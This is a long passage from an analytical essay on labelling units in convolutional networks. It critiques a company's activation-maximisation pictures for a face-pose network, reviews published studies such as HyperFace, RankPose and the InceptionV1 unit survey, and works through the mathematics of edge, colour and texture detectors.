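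The second and third layers looked more orderly. Almost every unit gave a recognisable pattern, often with a two-dimensional structure that suggested corners and angles, and many pictures seemed to show edges of different thicknesses. The company tentatively concluded that these layers were learning something about texture. In the dense layers, each picture had a pattern at particular places in the image. The company thought these might be ears, noses or something in the background, but did not decide which.

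First-layer filters are too small for some of these names to be right. A 3×3 filter covers a patch only three pixels wide and high, so it can't respond more strongly to a long graceful curve than to a short straight edge. It can't detect waviness either, so the waves in the wavy lines must come from the optimisation. The program starts from static, and it probably settles on slightly different stripes in different parts of the image and then has to join them up. The blue background comes from the display's false colouring.

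"Edge detector" is a reasonable name for a unit whose maximising image consists of lines, but the image leaves out part of what the filter does. If the program maximises the mean of the map after ReLU, as the official Keras code example *Visualizing what convnets learn* does, the best image for the filter in the worked example consists of alternating dark and bright vertical stripes, each two pixels wide. The mirror-image filter, 1, 0, −1, responds to the opposite edge but has the same best image. The nine weights would show which of the two filters it is, and *What is Activation Maximization?*, the documentation page for the function the company used, recommends printing them for the first layer.

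A bright maximising image is also weaker evidence than it seems that a filter detects light. Suppose each row of a 3 × 3 filter is −1, 0, 3. A dark-to-bright edge with a step of 9 gives 3 × 27 = 81, and a uniformly bright patch of 9s gives 3 × (27 − 9) = 54, so the edge gives the stronger response at any one position. But a plain bright image gives 54 at every position, and no arrangement of edges reaches that average because each dark-to-bright edge has a dark area beside it, where the response is zero. The maximising image for this filter is therefore plain white, even though its strongest single response is to an edge.

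Gravity Jack also tried many penalty weights and judged the results by whether they looked good, which gives chance patterns more opportunities to appear. The company noticed this problem itself and warned that in several cases an interesting pattern never came back in later runs. A fairer procedure would fix the weight in advance, run each unit several times, and name a unit only for a pattern that recurs.

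### The two output units

The picture for the "left" unit should be the easiest to check, because training gave that unit its meaning. Gravity Jack thought it looked a bit like a face pointing to "camera left (if you squint)". But the company had explained in its previous post that a "left" face in this data set points to the right-hand side of the picture. Either Gravity Jack wrote the wrong direction by mistake or the viewer saw a face turned the wrong way, and the picture was so vague that nobody noticed.

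The company also found that the "not left" picture looked like the complement of the "left" one, and correctly put this down to the softmax. If $z_0$ and $z_1$ are the values of the "not left" and "left" units before the softmax, then

$$p_{\text{left}} = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0}+e^{z_1}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_0)}}$$

and the probability of "not left" is 1 minus this. Only the difference between $z_1$ and $z_0$ counts, so whatever raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount. The two pictures contain one piece of information between them. The program can also raise $p_{\text{left}}$ by lowering $z_0$, so the "left" picture may partly show the absence of whatever excites the "not left" unit.

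The softmax also causes difficulty because the slope of $p_{\text{left}}$ with respect to the difference is $p_{\text{left}}(1-p_{\text{left}})$, which is close to zero once the probability nears 1. The program then has almost no gradient to follow, even if the image still shows nothing recognizable. The documentation for tf-keras-vis, a later tool of the same kind, warns in *Visualizing Dense layer using ActivationMaximization* that softmax can obstruct the pictures. Its example replaces the softmax with a linear output before making them, leaving the trained weights unchanged.

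Gravity Jack tried something similar but trained a new network, with a linear output and a different loss function (mean squared error). The two output pictures became less complementary. The company now saw a clear face in the "left" one, again looking to "camera left", and possibly chin positions for looking straight, right or up in the other. These pictures may well be better, but the new network also had new weights, so the improvement could come from the missing softmax or from the different training. Removing the softmax from the original network would have separated these two explanations.

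The label "detects left-facing faces" would have been inaccurate even if the picture had clearly shown a left-facing face. A rough calculation from the test log for Gilbert in Gravity Jack's earlier post shows why. The network's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave the correct answer. For Gilbert's 375 images the loss was 1.03, a total of about 387. The 325 correct answers each had p above one half, so each added at most 0.69, or about 225 together. That leaves at least 161 for the 50 left-facing images, an average of 3.2 each, which corresponds to a typical p of 4% or less. So the "left" unit hardly responded to Gilbert's head when it was turned to the left.

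### Are units without a pattern unused?

Gravity Jack reasoned that not much excites the units whose pictures stay as static, so the later layers probably don't use them and the network may have more filters than it needs. The network may have too many filters, but the pictures are poor evidence of this because a picture can stay as static for several reasons.

The slope of ReLU is zero below the unit's threshold. If the starting image leaves the unit at zero everywhere, the program has no direction in which to move the pixels, and only the penalties change the static. A dead unit would behave like this, but so would a working unit whose threshold is above anything in the starting noise. The penalties can also outweigh the unit's response. *What is Activation Maximization?* gives this as the likely reason for a "garbage" picture and advises setting all the penalty weights to zero, then raising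 total variation gradually. The newer tool's default settings suit one of the library's ready-made networks, according to tf-keras-vis' *tf_keras_vis.activation_maximization*, so there is no reason to expect them to work on a small network for faces. Finally, some filters really do respond best to a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next, which looks like static to a person and is exactly what the total-variation penalty discourages.

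Of these cases, only the dead unit is certain to be useless.

A unit with weak responses can also matter to the network. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, measured the first-layer edge filters of a large object-recognition network on photographs. The five filters tuned to the broadest patterns had an average response of 90, and the five tuned to the finest had an average of 5.4. The researchers suggested that the next layer may give the weak filters larger weights so that both kinds can influence it. If this is possible, the size of a response alone can't show whether later layers use it. Setting a unit to zero and rerunning the test images would measure its use directly.

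As its own check, the company trained a second network with half as many filters in each convolutional layer. According to Gravity Jack, this network scored 100% on its CMU test images and did about as well as the original on the three employees. Far fewer of its pictures were static or bright all over, which the company took as confirmation that the units behind such pictures had not been useful.

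The experiment supports the claim that a smaller network is enough for this task, although the test set, which included rescaled copies, was not very demanding. It doesn't show that the static units in the first network were idle, because the second network learned its filters from scratch. Halving the number of filters would also halve the number of static pictures if nothing else changed. The company's reading would be supported only if the proportion of static pictures fell, and the post doesn't report proportions.

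### Similar pictures and different results

Gravity Jack made five more changes and trained a new network for each. The table gives the results in Gravity Jack's terms because the company reported most of them in words.

| Change | Test results | HappyMaps |
|---|---|---|
| Half the filters | 100% on CMU, employees about as before | About the same, fewer static or bright ones |
| Several more dense layers | CMU very good, employees poor, Ryan "exceptionally bad" | Output very similar, other layers about the same |
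| Wider dense layers | Training slightly worse, employees about as before | The same |
| Four classes (left, right, up, straight) | CMU good, Gilbert and Sarah about as before, Ryan a "disaster" | Output unreadable, convolutional layers about the same |
| No dense layers except the output | CMU good, employees poor, now including Sarah | Output the same, convolutional layers not very different |
| No softmax | About as before | Output clearer, convolutional layers similar |

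The company concluded from the first change that the smaller network "has learned roughly the same thing", and it said much the same of the wider one. By the end of the series, it was recommending checking that two networks' HappyMaps matched as a shortcut to avoid testing the networks extensively.

The table contains good reasons not to do this. When the company removed the dense layers, the output pictures looked the same, but the network did poorly on Sarah, the one employee whom the original had classified well. With extra dense layers, the pictures again looked the same, but Ryan's results became much worse. Someone who chose between these networks by their HappyMaps would have missed both changes. In the last row, the output pictures were different but the test results were about the same.

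The pictures from the four-class network's convolutional layers looked like those from the other networks, although its task was different. The company took this as support for transfer learning, which means reusing the early layers of a trained network for a new task. The early layers may well be reusable here, but filters that differ in direction, threshold or strength could still produce pictures that look alike. The direct test is to copy those layers into a new network, keep them fixed, train only the rest, and measure how well the network performs.

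The pictures did not help explain why the network failed on Gravity Jack's employees, the problem that had started the investigation. Gravity Jack admitted at the end that it still had no insight into the cause, but guessed that the network might be responding to a left-facing face at one particular place in the image. This guess is easy to test without pictures of units, by shifting the CMU photographs a few pixels at a time.

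### The missing untrained network

None of the company's comparisons included an untrained network, which is simple to make by building the same architecture and leaving the weights at their random starting values. If running the same program with the same penalties on that network also produces wavy lines, bright fields and static, those pictures are not evidence of what training produced.

At least some striped patterns are to be expected, because nearly any set of nine weights, trained or random, responds more strongly to stripes of one width and direction than to others. A program that maximises the response will therefore tend to find stripes. In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), Saxe, Koh and colleagues asked why some untrained networks produce useful features for object recognition. They answered that certain architectures with convolution and pooling are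 inherently frequency selective, meaning they respond best to patterns of a certain fineness, even with random weights. They attributed a surprising fraction of the performance of some leading methods of the time to the architecture alone.

The result from Saxe and colleagues offers another explanation for the similarity between the networks. All of them had convolution, pooling and the same kind of input, and the same program drew their pictures with the same kind of penalty. If these shared features account for most of a picture's appearance, the pictures would look alike regardless of what each network had learned. A viewer who could reliably pick out the trained units from a shuffled set of pictures of trained and untrained ones would have much better grounds for the labels. Saxe and colleagues did not study face pose or maximising images, so their result doesn't show that the company's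 edge detectors existed before training.

### Three inspections of real activation maps

Researchers have also named units from activation maps, which at least show responses to photographs. In three examples published from 2015 to 2020, the researchers chose what to show in quite different ways.

In *HyperFace*, Ranjan, Patel and Chellappa (2016) built a single network that finds faces, locates their landmarks, estimates head pose and recognises gender. It combines the outputs of three layers at different depths into one layer of 192 maps, each 6×6. They showed "a few selected feature maps" from this layer and assigned roles to four of them. Map 27 separates faces from other regions, map 186 is highly active for female faces, map 19 responds near the eyes and mouth, and map 96 gives a rough outline of the face's orientation. They considered the last two useful for finding landmarks and estimating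 pose.

They gave no rule for the selection and did not test the four labels. They did test the whole network, which recognised gender correctly in 97% of cases on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs. They could have used the same photographs to measure how well map 186 alone separates women from men. The maps' low resolution also limits the conclusions they can support. The network scales each candidate face to 227×227 pixels, so each of the 36 values in a map represents a square about 38 pixels wide. On a face that fills the frame, the area "near the eyes and mouth" covers only a few of these squares.

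Ranjan and colleagues also state that some maps are dedicated to a single task. Activation maps can't establish this, because it is a claim about how the network uses the maps. All 192 maps feed one shared dense layer, and the branches for the separate tasks begin only after that layer, so the architecture doesn't reserve any map for gender or pose.

Selection alone can easily produce a label. Suppose an inspector has eight photographs, four of women and four of men, and a unit whose responses have nothing to do with gender. There are 70 ways to choose four photographs out of eight, so the chance that the unit's four strongest responses are all to the women is 1 in 70. Among 192 independent units of this kind, the chance that at least one does this is about 94%, and that unit's maps would look convincing. A few well-chosen faces therefore can't confirm the label for map 186. The calculation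 doesn't refute the label either, because units in a real network are not independent, and training for gender recognition makes it quite likely that some of them do respond to gender.

In *RankPose*, Dai, Wong and Chen (2020) used activation maps to compare two ways of training a network. Their method feeds in two photographs of the same person and adds a penalty for putting the two angles in the wrong order to the usual penalty for wrong angles. For a single input image, they compared maps from three depths of their network with the corresponding maps from a network trained on the usual penalty alone. They saw sharper edges in their own network's maps and stronger activation near what they call abstract landmarks, such as the outline of the face and the edges of the eyes and mouth.

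They did not explain how they chose the photograph or the maps. They scaled the activation values to run from 0 to 1. If they scaled each map separately, "stronger" can only mean stronger than elsewhere in the same map.

Besides printing maps, Dai and colleagues calculated the variance of the values within each map of the network's first block and plotted the distribution. Their own network had the highest variances, which they interpreted as a sign that it was better at extracting local features. This method avoids hand-picking maps, but variance doesn't depend on where the values are. A map that is bright along the edge of the hair or the background could score as high as one that is bright around the eyes and mouth. Comparing the activation near marked landmarks with the activation elsewhere would have tested the label.

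Their main experiment measured the network's accuracy. On BIWI, adding the ordering penalty reduced the mean error from 6.08° to 4.07°, and changing how the network outputs angles reduced it further to 3.71°. These large improvements show that the training method works, but not whether any unit responds to landmarks.

The live viewer that Yosinski and colleagues released in 2015 shows all the activation maps of a layer at once while the network processes a photograph or webcam video. Their network was similar to AlexNet, an early large object-recognition network, and its fifth convolutional layer had 256 units, each with a 13×13 map. A user can move, cover part of the scene or hold up an object, and watch which maps change.

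With this tool they labelled unit 151 in the fifth layer a face detector, although the training set has no category for faces. The nine training images that activated it most were all human faces, which suggests the label "human-face detector". But the unit also responded to the face of a cat in front of the camera and to a photograph of lions, so they widened the label to human and animal faces. They also report that the response persisted when they changed the size, pose, lighting and surroundings of the face. In a face-pose network, a unit that responded equally to every pose would provide no information about the pose.

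Another unit in the same layer seemed to respond to dog faces, and its nine top images fit that label. In the viewer, it also activated on flowers printed on a blanket. None of the nine images contained flowers, so someone who looked only at those would have been confident in the wrong label. The unit's maximising images did show some trace of flowers.

Unlike the figures in *HyperFace* and *RankPose*, this tested the labels, because the user could look for an input that breaks the label, and sometimes found one. But the test was informal. Yosinski and colleagues don't report how many faces and other objects they tried, or how much more strongly unit 151 responds to faces. They discovered the response to flowers only because the blanket happened to be in view, since users tend to try whatever is at hand.

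They were more open than most about how they chose their examples. They tried 300 random combinations of penalty settings for the images that maximise a unit's activation, and kept four that gave recognisable and complementary results. They say that they picked the images in their main figure by hand to show variety and interpretability, and that not all units correspond to natural parts of objects. Their supplement shows one image for every filter in all five convolutional layers, so readers can judge how typical the chosen ones are.

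## Mathematical analysis: what colour, edge and texture detectors compute

The labels in the case reports are hard to test, partly because the reports define none of them. For a first-layer unit, simple arithmetic is enough to work out which images raise its response, so we can define "edge detector" and "colour detector" as conditions on the weights. The definition of "texture detector" also depends on how the network combines responses from different places.

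### Edge detectors

An edge is a place where brightness changes sharply in one direction, so the simplest edge detector is a derivative. If I(x, y) is the brightness of the image, its rate of change in the direction θ is

$$D_\theta I = \cos\theta \,\frac{\partial I}{\partial x} + \sin\theta \,\frac{\partial I}{\partial y}$$

On a grid of pixels, the difference between the right-hand and left-hand neighbours of a pixel takes the place of ∂I/∂x. The filter from the worked example, with −1, 0, 1 in every row, adds up three such differences. The same filter turned on its side measures change from top to bottom, and the sum of the two measures change along a diagonal:

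```
-1  0  1       -1 -1 -1       -2 -1  0
-1  0  1   +    0  0  0   =   -1  0  1
-1  0  1        1  1  1        0  1  2
```

A filter for any other orientation θ is the sum of cos θ times the first filter and sin θ times the second. If brightness rises smoothly by an amount a per pixel in the direction α, the first filter gives 6a cos α, the second gives 6a sin α, and the mixture gives 6a cos(θ − α). The response therefore falls slowly as the image turns away from the preferred direction θ. It is still 71% of the maximum at 45° and half at 60°, so a "vertical-edge detector" of this kind also responds to many edges that are not vertical.

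Many trained filters have several stripes instead of a single step from dark to bright. The usual model for these is the Gabor filter, which *Learning Through Time in the Thalamocortical Loops* (2014) defines as a sine wave with a chosen orientation, multiplied by a bell-shaped weighting. In one common notation,

$$g(x,y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x'^2}{2\sigma_x^2}-\frac{y'^2}{2\sigma_y^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\varphi\right)$$

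$$x' = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta$$

Here θ is the orientation, λ is the width of one full cycle of the wave, and σₓ and σᵧ set how far the bell curve extends across and along the stripes. The phase φ determines which feature the filter responds to best. At 0° the filter has a positive stripe in the middle and responds best to a bright line. At −90° it is negative on the left and positive on the right, and responds best to a dark-to-bright edge. Adding 180° to any phase reverses the filter's polarity by multiplying every weight by −1. The bright-line filter then responds best to a dark line, and the dark-to-bright edge filter to a bright-to-dark edge.

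At 3×3, the derivative and Gabor filters are often identical. With θ = 0°, λ = 4 and φ = −90°, the wave takes the values −1, 0, 1 at three neighbouring pixels. If σᵧ is very large, all three rows are equal and the result is the filter from the worked example. If σᵧ is 0.85 pixels, the top and bottom rows are half as strong as the middle one, which gives the Sobel kernel, a standard edge filter. The wavelength cannot be determined from a 3×3 filter, because at this phase any λ above two pixels gives the same pattern apart from its strength.

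How closely trained filters match the Gabor formula depends on the network and on which filters the researchers keep. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) fits Gabor functions to a layer of trained filters and keeps the 48 best fits. Its network has an extra filtering stage before that layer. Without that stage, the layer contains a mixture of Gabor-like filters and round blobs with no preferred orientation.

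An edge detector should also ignore uniform brightness, so its weights must add up to zero. Gabor filters with a phase of ±90° meet this condition, but others may not. With φ = 0°, λ = 3 and σₓ = 1, three neighbouring weights are −0.30, 1 and −0.30. They look like a line detector, but they add up to 0.39, so a uniform area of 9s still gives about 3.5 per row. *A trainable monogenic ConvNet layer robust in front of large contrast changes* (2021) mentions this nonzero sum as a known weakness of Gabor filters at some settings and uses a modified version, the log-Gabor filter, to avoid it.

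### Colour detectors

Each pixel in a colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value, and a first-layer filter has a separate weight for each. One pixel is enough to show what makes a filter a colour detector. The table compares a filter that takes only the red value (weights 1, 0, 0) with one that subtracts green from red (weights 1, −1, 0).

| Colour of the pixel | Red, green, blue | Red only | Red minus green |
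|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 200, 20, 20 | 200 | 180 |
| White | 200, 200, 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Magenta | 200, 20, 200 | 200 | 180 |
| Dark red | 100, 10, 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Pink | 200, 110, 110 | 200 | 90 |

The red-only filter gives white and red the same score, so it does not work as a red detector. To ignore white and grey, a filter needs opponent weights, which are positive for some colour channels and negative for others. A grey pixel has the same value v in all three channels and contributes v times the sum of the three weights, so that sum must be zero. In a 3×3 filter, it must be zero at each of the nine positions. If only the total of all 27 weights is zero, the filter ignores uniform grey but may still respond to an edge between black and white.

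We can split any set of colour weights into a part that measures brightness and a part that measures colour. The brightness part is the average of the three weights, repeated in each channel, and the colour part is the remainder. For the red-only filter, the two parts are (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). White gives 200 from the brightness part and 0 from the colour part, while red gives 80 and 120. The split therefore distinguishes two responses of 200 that would look identical in an activation map.

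Opponent weights still don't measure hue alone. The red-minus-green filter doesn't distinguish red from magenta, and its output is 90 for both dark red and pink. "More red than green", for example, would be a more accurate name than "red detector".

Many colour units respond to a boundary between colours. Suppose a filter has weights (1, −1, 0) on the left and (−1, 1, 0) on the right. Its output is 180 + 180 = 360 when the red from the table is on the left and an equally strong green (20, 200, 20) is on the right. For a uniform red area, its output is 180 − 180 = 0. This filter detects colour contrast, and labelling it a red or green detector would wrongly predict a response to a plain wall of that colour.

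Filters in a greyscale network such as Gravity Jack's cannot detect colour, however deep they are. Two scenes with different colours can produce the same greyscale photograph, and the network then produces the same activations in every layer. Any colour in its HappyMaps therefore comes from how the maps are displayed. A filter could learn a feature that tends to accompany a colour, such as the darkness of lips, but it would respond the same way to anything else with that shape and brightness.

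Feeding the CMU photographs into a network trained on colour images usually means copying the grey value into all three channels. A perfectly opponent first-layer unit then has a weighted sum of zero everywhere, and its output depends only on its bias, so its maps may be blank even though the unit isn't dead.

### Texture detectors

A texture is a pattern that repeats across an area, such as hair or knitted wool. A texture detector should respond to the pattern as a whole without depending on where each strand or stitch falls. A linear filter can't do this. If we average its map over a large area, before ReLU, each weight multiplies the same average brightness $\bar I$, apart from small differences at the borders:

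$$\text{average response} \approx \bar{I} \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}$$

If a filter's weights add up to zero, its average response to hair, wool or a blank wall is about zero, because the positive and negative responses cancel.

ReLU prevents the cancellation. The filter from the worked example, applied to vertical stripes two pixels wide with brightness repeating 0, 0, 9, 9, gives sums that repeat 27, 27, −27, −27 and average zero. After ReLU they become 27, 27, 0, 0, which average 13.5. Moving the stripes sideways doesn't change this average. Horizontal stripes and a blank wall both give zero, so the average after ReLU measures how much vertical striping the area contains. Applying ReLU, or another function that stops the signs from cancelling, is called rectification, and combining the results over an area is called pooling. A texture detector built from zero-mean filters needs to rectify the filter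 outputs before pooling them.

The type of pooling also matters. In a row of 28 positions, a single dark-to-bright edge gives two responses of 27, an average of about 1.9, compared with 13.5 for the stripes, but the maximum is 27 in both cases. Average pooling measures how much of the area has the pattern, while max pooling only detects whether the pattern occurs. The 2×2 max pooling in many small networks covers just two positions in each direction, but a filter in the next layer with positive weights at neighbouring positions computes a weighted average of the pooled responses, so it can still measure how much of a larger area has the pattern.

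By this definition, a first-layer unit can't be a texture detector, because shifting the stripes by two pixels changes its response at a given position from 27 to 0. Gravity Jack's suggestion that the second and third layers learned something about texture is at least arithmetically possible.

*Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) gives a stricter definition. It describes a unit in VGG-19, an object-recognition network, that responds to a dark grid on a brighter background. The response depends on the spacing and colour of the grid lines but not on their position or orientation. The paper calls such units texture detectors and places them at one end of a spectrum, with shape detectors, for which the pattern's position matters, at the other. The vertical-stripe detector above would not meet this definition because it depends on orientation,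 and a unit that responds only to hair hanging straight down might not either. The grid unit also shows that one unit can need both a texture label and a colour label.

### Why one map fits many filters

With these definitions, a label is a claim about weights, but people often label a filter from its activation map. The map alone may not determine the weights. To see why, write the nine pixel values of each 3×3 patch as one row of a table P, and the nine weights of the filter as a column w. Leaving out the bias, the map before ReLU is

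$$r = Pw$$

Suppose that another set of nine numbers, v, gives zero on every patch, so that Pv = 0. Then

$$P(w + v) = Pw + Pv = r$$

Adding v changes the filter but leaves the map exactly as it was. In geometrical terms, v is orthogonal to all the patches.

The map in the worked example does not determine the filter's nine weights, because the nine patches come in only three kinds, with rows of 0, 0, 9, or 0, 9, 9, or 9, 9, 9. If a, b and c are the sums of the filter's left, middle and right columns, then 9c = 27, 9(b + c) = 27 and 9(a + b + c) = 0. The column sums are therefore −3, 0 and 3, but each sum could be divided among its column's three weights in any way, so six of the nine degrees of freedom remain open.

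The Sobel kernel and a kernel with weights only in the middle row show the consequences:

```
  Sobel         middle row only      difference (v)

-1  0  1           0  0  0             -1  0  1
-2  0  2          -4  0  4              2  0 -2
-1  0  1           0  0  0             -1  0  1
```

Both kernels have column sums of −4, 0 and 4, so they give the same output on every image that is constant from top to bottom. But on a patch with zeros in the left column and 9, 0, 9 in the right column, the Sobel kernel gives 9 + 0 + 9 = 18 and the other gives 0.

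Adding ten times v to the middle-row kernel gives a filter whose top and bottom rows are each −10, 0, 10 and whose middle row is 16, 0, −16. This reverses the polarity of the middle row, yet the filter still produces the same map for every vertically constant image. "Vertical-edge detector" would be a poor description of what it does on other images.

More varied images reduce the ambiguity because each new kind of patch adds an equation that v must satisfy. A full-size CMU photograph is 128 × 120 pixels and contains 126 × 118 = 14,868 patches. Almost any real photograph has nine linearly independent patches, which are enough to find the nine weights of a first-layer filter exactly if we have the map before ReLU and at full numerical precision.

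A viewer usually sees activation maps only after ReLU and rescaling. A zero after ReLU means only that the filter's weighted sum plus the bias was zero or less, so a mostly dark map places few constraints on the weights. Rescaling each map separately also hides the filter's overall strength.

Limited precision hides more differences between filters, because neighbouring pixels in photographs are so similar that fine-grained patterns, such as v, vary much less from patch to patch than broad ones do. Suppose that patches vary 100 times less along a fine pattern than along the filter's own pattern, and we add the fine pattern at three quarters of the filter's strength. The typical change in the map is then 0.75% of its standard deviation, or about half a grey level in the display that Deep Learning with Python uses, which has 64 grey levels per standard deviation. A viewer would therefore see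 the same map from both filters, although their weights are quite different.

In deeper layers, different filters can again produce exactly the same activation map for a given photograph. A second-layer filter with 288 weights and a 6×6 output map gives only 36 equations per photograph, so one photograph leaves at least 252 degrees of freedom. Anyone with a copy of the network can read the weights directly instead of guessing them.

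### Reading the weights of two early pose networks

Mitchell's face-pose network is one of the easiest to interpret. His textbook, *Machine Learning*, prints all 2,899 of the network's weights: 2,880 from the 960 pixels to the three hidden units, 12 from the hidden units to the outputs, and seven thresholds.

The hidden unit described earlier, which favours heads turned to the right, is the second of three and only half of Mitchell's explanation of the "right" output. That output also has a strong negative weight from the third hidden unit, which stays close to zero because the bright face lines up with its large negative weights. This explanation has better support than a picture of one hidden unit would give, because it follows the calculation to the output. The "up" output has a large positive weight from the first hidden unit and a large negative one from the second. The second unit therefore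 contributes to at least two of the four outputs, so "right-facing detector" would be too narrow a name for it.

The underdetermination argument also explains why Mitchell's pictures became clearer when he started the weights at zero. A hidden unit has 960 pixel weights, but he trained the network on 260 images, so at least 700 independent combinations of weights have no effect on the unit's response to any training image. Training only adds or subtracts multiples of the training images, so it never changes those combinations. If the weights start at random values, the combinations keep their random values and appear in the picture as noise. Starting the weights at zero avoids this noise.

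University of Nevada, Reno's *Homework* (2012), a student assignment on the CMU photographs, supplies a program that prints a hidden unit's weights as an image, and it recommends retraining from scratch if the images look like noise. The program prints the lowest weight as black and the highest as white, so zero has no fixed shade and positive weights are hard to tell from negative ones. If the weights run from −1 to 3, zero appears as a dark grey, about level 64 out of 255.

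Fitzpatrick, in *Detecting head orientation*, an undated course project, trained an even smaller network. It shrinks the picture to 16×16 pixels and has two hidden units and four outputs (left, right, up and down). The weights of each hidden unit form a round patch, positive on one side and negative on the other, and the two patches are at right angles to each other. These are the weights from the hidden units to the outputs:

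| Weight | Left | Right | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From hidden unit 1 | 8.0 | −8.4 | −8.2 | 7.4 |
| From hidden unit 2 | −8.3 | 8.0 | −8.3 | 7.6 |
| Bias | −3.7 | −3.7 | 4.1 | −11.0 |

If we treat each hidden unit as either off (0) or on (1), the table gives each direction its own combination of the two units. "Right" is positive only when unit 1 is off and unit 2 is on, since 8.0 − 3.7 = 4.3. "Left" needs the reverse, "up" needs both off, and "down" needs both on. Unit 1 is therefore on for left and down, and unit 2 is on for right and down. Neither unit corresponds to a single direction, so it would be wrong to name them after the outputs.

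Fitzpatrick concluded from the weights that the network uses broad areas of light and dark and relies on hair being darker than skin. If so, the network should do worse on people with fair hair. After training on two people without fair hair, it made four errors on 22 pictures of a fair-haired woman. This is weak support for the prediction, because the network also made three errors on 20 pictures of another new person, after training on more people. Changing the hair colour digitally in the same photographs would be a better test.

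### The survey of InceptionV1

The largest attempt to name convolutional units partly from their weights is a 2020 survey by Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI, which covers all 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). They sorted the units into families after examining each unit's incoming weights, its use in the next layer, its maximising images and the photographs that excite it.

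In the first layer, 85% of the filters belong to two families, Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, according to *Distill*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter article about the survey. The fifth layer has more than a dozen families, including detectors for small heads and for circles. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) lists the second layer's families as low frequency, Gabor, colour contrast, complex Gabor, multicolour, colour, hatch and uncategorised. In the third layer, about a quarter of the units are line detectors, and texture detectors become common.

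A complex Gabor unit responds to an edge largely regardless of its exact position or which side is brighter. The incoming weights show that the unit adds up pairs of first-layer filters, with each filter in a pair the negative of the other. If one filter gives a sum of r, the other gives −r, and after ReLU their total is |r|. An edge that gives 27 in one polarity and −27 in the other therefore produces a total of 27 in both cases. To tolerate changes in position as well, the unit can combine a pair that prefers edges with a pair that prefers lines. As a striped pattern moves sideways, the two pairs give totals proportional to |sin α| and |cos α|, where α depends on the position of the stripes. The sum of these totals stays between 1 and 1.41 times the maximum response of one filter. The unit thus computes rectification followed by pooling across filters instead of across positions.

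The survey's label "black-and-white detectors", for units in the fourth layer, also follows from the weights. Almost all of these units' large incoming weights are negative and come from colour units. With a bias of 10 and weights of −1, for example, such a unit outputs 10 on a grey patch, where the colour units are inactive, and 0 once their total activation reaches 10. Maximising images and example photographs could suggest the label, but the weights explain why colour suppresses the unit.

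Olah and colleagues believe that some of the families are real, but describe many others as categories of convenience or as ones in which they have little confidence. They studied some units in detail and others for only a few minutes. They describe the first-layer filters of InceptionV1 as messy compared with those of other networks, perhaps because the training methods of the time worked poorly on early layers. Many of these filters therefore satisfy the formal definitions only roughly.

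*Neuron-based explanations* partly checked the labels by searching for the properties they imply without going unit by unit. It applied independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, to the first layer and drew pictures of the 16 components it found. The components included all the expected properties: frequency, angle and phase for the Gabor family, and colour pairs such as green against purple and orange against blue. This suggests that the layer does encode these properties, although people had to interpret these pictures too.

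Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, examined unit 44 in the second layer, which the survey had left uncategorised. She used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a larger dictionary. It divided the unit's responses among brightness gradients in several directions, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. The unit may have been hard to label because it takes part in several computations at once. Gorton calls her paper a very early report and presents chosen examples, so it doesn't show how many of the uncategorised units are like this one.

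### Why first layers look alike

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, found evidence that Gabor-like and colour-contrast filters need not be useful for the task, even though they appear in the first layers of many networks. They used principal component analysis to break image patches into patterns, from broad to fine, and measured how strongly all of a layer's filters together respond to each one. These measurements make up the layer's energy profile.

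Chowers and Weiss trained VGG11, an object-recognition network, on several image sets, including the celebrity faces of CelebA. On the faces, networks with different random starting weights had almost identical profiles, with a correlation of 0.99, while the correlation between trained and untrained profiles was −0.18. The trained filters respond mostly to patterns of medium fineness. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, the profile hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.96 on the faces. They also fixed the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the rest on small photographs of objects, and deep networks did about as well as when every layer was trained.

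To explain this, they analysed a simplified network with one convolutional layer and no ReLU. They assumed that the labels have no correlation with any single patch pattern. If λᵢ is the typical strength of pattern i in the training patches, η the step size and t the number of training steps, then the energy of the filters for that pattern is roughly

$$e_i \propto \frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i}$$

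Early in training this is proportional to λᵢ, so the filters follow the strongest, broadest patterns. Much later it approaches 1/λᵢ, and the fine patterns dominate. Stopping in between favours patterns of medium fineness. The formula doesn't include the labels, and Chowers and Weiss report that it fits the profiles of real networks very well.

I expect their assumption to hold for face pose too. Nearly all the patterns have weights that sum to about zero, and as with textures, the average of such a pattern over a whole image is close to zero whichever way the head is turned.

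An edge filter in the first layer of a face-pose network is therefore poor evidence that the network uses edges to find the pose, because training on meaningless labels would probably have produced similar filters. However, the profile describes the layer as a whole, not its individual filters. A layer with one vertical and one horizontal edge filter has the same profile as a layer with two suitably scaled diagonal ones, so networks with identical profiles can still need different filter labels.

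### Weights beyond the first layer

Beyond the first layer, displaying the weights directly shows little, because they apply to the outputs of other units. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to address this.

The quickest is to factorise the weights. A filter that takes in C units has a weight w(x, y, c) for each position and each input unit. The method approximates these with three patterns:

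$$w(x,y,c) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{3} a_k(x,y)\, b_k(c)$$

Each bₖ is a fixed mixture of input units, and aₖ shows where in the filter that mixture counts. For a 3×3 filter with 32 inputs, using three mixtures replaces 288 weights with 3 × 9 + 3 × 32 = 123 numbers. The 27 numbers that describe positions can be printed as a 3×3 picture, with red, green and blue standing for the three mixtures rather than for hues. Voss and colleagues compute the mixtures with a form of non-negative matrix factorisation. They recommend the method as a quick check that a filter has learned some spatial structure, but warn that it reveals little about what the filter does in the wider network.

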